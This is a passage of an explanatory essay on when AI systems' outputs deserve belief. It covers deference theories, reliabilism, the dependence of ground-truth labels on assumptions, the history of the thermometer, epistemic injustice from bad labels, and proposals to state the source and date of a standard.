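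Researchers can also withhold the correct answers from training and use them only for testing, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. This gives a fair score on questions that someone can answer, but applying the method to questions that nobody can answer assumes that it works equally well there. Experiments that change a model's activations don't remove this assumption, because they can show that the model uses a feature but not whether the feature represents truth or expert opinion.

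For the two probes that differ on 200 statements, independently checking 20 of them would be enough to tell which probe tracks truth. If the check is sound, it will agree with the probe for truth on all 20. A probe can therefore be useful before anyone trusts it, because it shows which cases to check. A hospital could compare a probe's reading with the model's output and arrange follow-up scans for a few of the patients on whom the two disagree.

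## When an AI system's statements deserve to be believed

Most people who read an AI system's diagnosis or a chatbot's answer can't check it, for instance with a follow-up scan, so they have to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers have long asked the same question about doctors, teachers and priests, and they disagree about how much listeners should still rely on their own judgment when an authority tells them something.

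### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Suppose a patient thinks a mole looks suspicious and a doctor calls it harmless. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons on the question, so the patient should set aside the earlier reasons for suspicion. Philosophers call this view preemptionism, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* traces it to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate command replaces a citizen's own reasons for acting.

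*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for deferring to AI, which is based on track records. If an authority is right more often than the listener, any compromise between their views leaves the listener less accurate than full deference would. For example, if a doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a patient on 70%, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 34% of the questions. A patient who always defers is right 90% of the time, while one who sides with the doctor in a random half of the disagreements is right 80% of the time.

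On the rival "total evidence" view, the authority's word is one more piece of evidence, though often a weighty one. In this example both views lead to the same answers, because anyone who weighs the two opinions correctly will side with the doctor every time. But the total evidence view gives a better idea of how confident to be. When the two opinions agree, they are right about 95% of the time, and when they disagree, the doctor is right about 79% of the time. A patient who discards the earlier opinion can only be 90% confident in both cases.

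The total evidence view also allows for a listener who knows something the authority doesn't. Suppose that in 10 of 100 cases the patient has extra evidence, such as how fast the mole has grown, and is right in nine of them while the doctor is right in five. Overruling the doctor in those cases gains four correct answers. But an overconfident patient might also overrule the doctor in 20 ordinary cases, getting about 14 right where the doctor would get about 19. That loses about five correct answers, so always deferring would have been slightly better. A listener is therefore better off with the total evidence view than with preemptionism if they can tell when they know better than the authority, and worse off if they can't.

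Lange argues that the usual objections to preemptionism apply with more force to AI. A system's success can make it look infallible, so users assume it has already considered their evidence. A doctor who defers to a system that gives no reasons gives up a medical argument and gets nothing in its place. Lange adds that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt, which describes image classifiers better than present-day chatbots.

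Lange's rule is to defer to a system that has proved more reliable, except in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

These exceptions are sensible, but two of them may fail when the labels are wrong. A system that has perfectly learned a faulty labelling convention has no recorded errors, and a second system trained on the same labels won't disagree with it.

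A listener also needs grounds for choosing an authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing on its authority alone. A preemptionist can reply that deference replaces only the patient's reasons about the mole, not the reasons for trusting the doctor. With an AI system, the reasons for trust are often test scores.

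### Whether a machine can be an authority

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands far more about a field than the listener does. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) summarises a problem that the philosopher Rico Hauswald sees in applying this view to language models. Knowledge seems to require beliefs, which the models may lack, yet people consult them much as they consult experts. Hauswald responds by changing the definition of authority, rather than denying that models are authorities or crediting them with beliefs. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as strong indicators that certain claims are true, and the outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

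Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense that they produce talk without concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi also objects that the models can't take responsibility for their outputs.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an AI system need not understand truth to give justified outputs, as long as it reliably tracks it. The complaint that AI systems produce bullshit, meaning statements made without concern for truth, proves little by itself, since a barometer has no concern for truth either and can still be reliable.

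Other philosophers have developed the objection about responsibility. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the widely accepted view that scientists who depend on one another's work need to trust people they can hold to account, and argues that opaque AI systems don't fit this view. A diagnosis doesn't become more accurate when a company accepts liability for it, but accountability matters over time because someone has to answer for the labels and correct them.

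*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) argues that high accuracy does not make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires a kind of understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. The paper responds to scholars who had suggested that people may have an obligation to rely on a highly accurate system. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, it grants AI only weak authority, in certain contexts. The claim about abilities was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now that an AI model, guided by a mathematician, has produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though one can still ask whether producing a proof amounts to understanding it.

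Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that redefining authority achieves much. A patient wants to know whether the diagnosis is likely to be right, and no definition of "authority" can settle that. Bell suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human witness to answer a particular question, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. This avoids the dispute over whether models have beliefs.

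### Trusting a process for its reliability

Hauswald's definition depends heavily on the word "reliably". The philosopher Alvin Goldman had already made reliability central to his theory of justified belief, process reliabilism. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make another good cup tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

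Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than anyone could follow. In their version, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. Goldman doesn't require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources:

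- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness:** agreement among models built in different ways.
- **Track record:** past successes and failures with similar techniques.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists' judgment of the assumptions and results, which is rather weak evidence on its own.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented populations linked by travel. The predicted timing of the epidemic's peak was very similar in both, although the share of people affected was 5–10% higher in the second. But both started from the same initial conditions, so comparing their results could not have exposed a mistake in those conditions.

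Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and describes a system whose accuracy does not justify believing its output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals, using more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC was 0.954, which means that in about 95% of pairs of one "criminal" and one "non-criminal" photograph, it gave the "criminal" photograph the higher score. Durán reads the figure less strictly, as meaning that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly.

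Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original network had found a real pattern connecting the photographs with the labels, but it doesn't show that the pattern had anything to do with crime. Durán argues that no score could justify calling someone a criminal because of their face, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to treat court convictions as ground truth.

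Durán therefore looks beyond technical performance to other signs of reliability, such as whether the system uses concepts from an accepted body of science and whether other researchers have debated and replicated its results. Durán considers all such signs provisional. They protect well against an assumption that experts reject, such as the idea that a person's face shows whether they are a criminal, but less well when experts share the assumption, as many radiologists did with the knee grade.

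### The argument from ground truth

A user often sees no evidence of reliability except a test score. The trouble with labels suggests a general argument against relying on that score:

1. A source has authority for a listener on a kind of claim only if it is right about such claims more often than the listener.
2. The evidence that an AI system is right more often is its agreement with ground truth.
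3. The ground truth carries an assumption.
4. Where the assumption is false, agreement with the ground truth is no evidence of being right.
5. The system's score therefore gives it no authority on claims that depend on the assumption.

The requirement to be right more often is plausible, but how it applies depends on what counts as a "kind of claim". In the example of a thousand cases, the model that copied a faulty convention was right in 90% of cases overall but in none of the 100 that the convention got wrong. A listener who is right 70% of the time should defer to the model on the other 900 and ignore it on those 100. Philosophers call the choice of how broadly to define a kind the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed solution. Here, though, the assumption suggests a division between claims that depend on it and claims that don't.

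Ground truths also carry assumptions, but this alone proves little, since even a proof checker relies on axioms. An assumption undermines a claim only if the assumption is false and the claim depends on it.

If the label on a yes-or-no question is wrong, a system that matches it is wrong too, so agreement can be worse than no evidence. But a listener who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can still learn something from the overall score. Suppose a system matches 95% of the labels and 10% of the labels are wrong. Its accuracy is then between 85%, if it matches every wrong label, and 95%, if all its disagreements fall on wrong labels. Either figure may be much better than the listener could manage alone.

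The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't show that the system is wrong about the affected claims, and other evidence could show that it is right. The weak-to-strong experiments found that a model can do better than its labels, although the researchers needed correct labels to discover this. The system also keeps its authority on more modest claims. The care-management score, for example, was a good guide to what a patient would cost, but it had no such authority on whether two patients with equal scores were equally ill.

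The weakest premise is that agreement with ground truth is the only evidence for believing an AI system's statements. Often nobody has collected any other evidence, but other kinds exist.

### Predictions, experiments and use

If a system predicts rain tomorrow and the day stays dry, everyone can see that it was wrong, whoever labelled its training data. Experiments can test a system's output in the same way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system from the company BenevolentAI to search a network of links between drugs, genes and diseases, and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Durán uses the case to ask what could have justified believing that the drug might work. Randomised trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients, and that result did not depend on the system's training labels.

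One success doesn't establish a track record, especially if nobody counts the failures. In trials, too, researchers choose which outcome to measure, but a death is much harder to mislabel than a patient's "need".

Everyday use is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because it tests a system only if the system's failures come to light. When the cost score wrongly left a patient out of the extra-care programme, no record showed the error. Sometimes use also creates agreement between a system's predictions and its labels. If police send more patrols to a district because software predicts crime there, they will probably make more arrests there. If the software's label is arrests, its prediction will then seem correct.

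### Finding the claims that depend on the assumption

A reader can start by asking what someone recorded as the training label, such as a bill, a radiologist's grade or a vote between two answers. If the system's claim goes beyond that record, it relies on an assumption connecting the two. Asking this would have raised doubts about the care-management score, because its labels recorded bills rather than illness.

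Developers can also train a second system on a different label and examine the cases where the two systems disagree. The choice of label matters in those cases. This method can't reveal an assumption that both labels share.

Random checks by an independent method can reveal even an assumption that nobody has thought of, provided the method doesn't share it. If n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 6% after 50 checks and 1% after 300. Ruling out a fault that affects one case in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks. The results of these checks also go out of date. No check on articles from 2005 could have revealed that the Times classifier would miss a story about "BLM".

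An ordinary user can do little of this beyond asking the first question. The rest requires access to data that developers and hospitals hold.

### Whether human experts face the same regress

An independent check needs its own justification. A biopsy is better evidence of cancer than one radiologist's opinion of a mammogram, but a pathologist has to interpret the biopsy, and learned to do so from other pathologists. Durán and Formanek ask where such a chain of reliable processes ends, and leave the question open.

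Human experts face the same regress. Medical students learn from their teachers' diagnoses, take exams with answer keys and enter a profession whose members may share a mistake for generations. If the argument from ground truth rules out an AI system's authority on some claim, it also rules out the authority of a doctor whose only credential is agreement with the same standard.

Doctors usually have other reasons to be believed. A surgeon sees the inside of the knee, and some patients come back when a treatment fails. A model that developers train once and never update gets no such correction. But a hospital could record later outcomes and retrain its models on them, and many doctors never learn what happened to their patients. So the difference comes mainly from how people organise the work, which they could change.

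A more serious difference is that a model can be copied. Doctors who trained in different places may make different mistakes, so a second opinion can help. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, a patient who visits another of them gets the same opinion.

### How scientists improved the thermometer

The history of the thermometer shows that people can improve a standard without already having a better one, although the regress seems to imply that they can't. The makers of the first thermometers had no correct thermometer to compare them with. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs how scientists progressed from the sense of touch to a modern temperature scale.

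1. **Touch.** People could already tell hot from cold, at least when the difference was large.
2. **An instrument without numbers.** Around 1600, inventors made thermoscopes, glass tubes in which a liquid moved as the temperature changed. People had reason to trust these because they agreed with touch in clear cases. They then used them to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but a thermoscope gives the same reading for both.
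3. **Fixed points.** To add numbers, scientists needed events that always happen at the same temperature. A thermoscope could show that melting ice brought the liquid back to the same mark each time. Boiling water was less steady, since its temperature varied with air pressure and with the vessel. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, recommended using the steam instead.
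4. **The degrees in between.** Makers divided the distance between the fixed points evenly, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. But liquids differ. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, scientists would have had to know the true temperature already.
5. **A test of consistency.** In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. Two thermometers of the same type should agree even if their makers used different glass or a different amount of gas. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, and Regnault adopted them.
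6. **A theory.** William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. Thomson and James Joule then used ordinary thermometers to measure how real gases depart from the ideal behaviour in the theory. Scientists could use the results to correct gas thermometers.

Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. At each stage, scientists started from a standard they had accepted without proof and used it to build another that could correct the first.

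Regnault's method could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove that the remaining type was right, because instruments can agree and all be wrong. Chang explains how scientists can make progress without certainty.

This answers the regress but not the argument from ground truth. Scientists had good reason to trust early thermometers on which of two baths was hotter, though little reason to trust them on claims that depended on a liquid expanding evenly, such as whether one temperature lay exactly halfway between two others. They could use the reliable comparisons to find the thermometers' remaining faults.

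### The corresponding steps in AI

People came to trust the thermoscope because it agreed with touch where touch was clear, and they then used it to correct touch elsewhere. The pain network from the knee study nearly fits this pattern. Its developers also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade, and its score then accounted for pain that the grade did not explain. Trust in the 2021 kidney equation was easier to establish, because researchers could compare its estimates with direct measurements.

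Regnault's test is the easiest to copy, since it needs no correct answers. Developers change something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a request, the make of X-ray machine or the group of raters, and see whether the labels change. The raters who gave very different harm scores to two wordings of the same request failed such a test. The test has the same limit for labels as for thermometers, because raters who have all learned one convention will agree with each other, just as mercury thermometers made with the same kind of glass do.

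Thomson's step requires a theory of the target. Physiologists have one for kidney function, but nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a chatbot's answer good. Temperature also affects pressure, melting, boiling and much else, so a bad scale conflicts with many other observations. There are few such observations to check a rudeness rating against. When a target depends on people's reactions, researchers may do better to keep the whole range of raters' answers than to look for one correct scale.

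AI developers already practice a form of iteration when they use strong models to help correct an answer key, then score the next models against it. Whether this leads to progress depends on what each round adds. FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam added outside evidence by comparing the official answers with published research. If one model simply labels the training data for the next, the two may agree more and more closely because they share a mistake. Thermometer makers kept trying new materials and conditions, which could reveal their mistakes.

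### Wrongs to the people labelled

Bad labels can harm the people they describe as well as the listener. The philosopher Gordon Hull uses Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice to argue that such labels can wrong those people as knowers. Epistemic injustice has two main forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to give a person's word less credit than it deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts needed to make their experience understood.

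Hull finds testimonial injustice in software that helps courts decide whom to detain before trial, because its target variables are inaccurate and unjust proxies for what it is supposed to measure. Past arrests, for example, reflect where the police patrol as well as who breaks the law. A judge may still give the software's score more weight than what the defendant says.

Hull makes the same objection to Wu and Zhang's face classifier. Wu and Zhang told critics that because crime is rare in China, a person their network flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law. They meant this as a defence, but Hull thinks it shows how unjust it would be to trust such a result over almost anything the person could say.

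In Hull's view, systems that sort people into fixed categories, such as facial recognition, cause hermeneutical injustice because the categories reflect and perpetuate stereotypes. In a related case, users of HeartMob, a service for people facing online harassment, tended to feel unsupported when their experience did not fit its categories.

Cheap labelling contributes to both kinds of injustice. Reusing court records and existing categories costs little, while asking the people concerned takes time and money. Hull cites a study of computer-vision datasets that found their makers valued efficiency at the expense of care.

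Hull considers this a better explanation than procedural unfairness. An audit that counts errors against the faulty label can find similar error rates for two groups and still miss the problem, as the cost score showed.

One objection is that software has no prejudices, so the injustice must lie with the people who choose the labels or rely on the outputs. This is compatible with most of what Hull argues. Cheap labels aren't always unjust. A pain questionnaire like the one in the knee study costs little, and researchers who use it accept what patients say about their own pain.

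Hull's argument also gives listeners a practical reason to be cautious. The people a label describes often have evidence that the labelling process left out, and under Lange's rule such evidence is a reason not to defer.

### Stating the date and source of a standard

Many laboratories already print the name and year of the equation they used next to an estimate of kidney function. A doctor who sees the result change can then check whether the equation changed too. Developers could attach similar information to an AI system's output.

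| System | What the user sees | The same output with its standard |
|---|---|---|
| News classifier | "blacks" | At least a 20% estimated chance that an indexer at *The New York Times* between 1987 and 2007 would have used this heading |
| Care-management score | Candidate for extra care | Predicted cost of care next year is above the 97th percentile, based on insurance claims |
| MMLU score | 92% | Matched 92% of the answer key; reviewers estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error |

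A fuller statement would also include how the labellers treated doubtful cases and what any independent check had found. Both details were needed for the mushroom dataset, because its "poisonous" label included species of unknown edibility.

Current chatbots provide only part of this. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, and some publish dated versions of the principles they want their models to follow. But a cutoff is only the date of the latest training text, and the standard behind an answer may be much older. Talkie, for example, often answers as if the year were decades before its 1930 cutoff. Users seldom see the instructions that raters followed or how often the raters disagreed.

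Asking a chatbot about its training is unreliable, because it generates that answer in the same way as any other. A dependable statement would have to come from the developer's records, with ordinary software attaching it to the output.

Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, partly because they would need continuing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some narrow medical imaging tools come close. The standard for such a tool is also easier to state, since the tool may have a single label from a known source. A chatbot's answer may depend on millions of documents and many thousands of ratings, so tracing one sentence back to the standards behind it is much harder.
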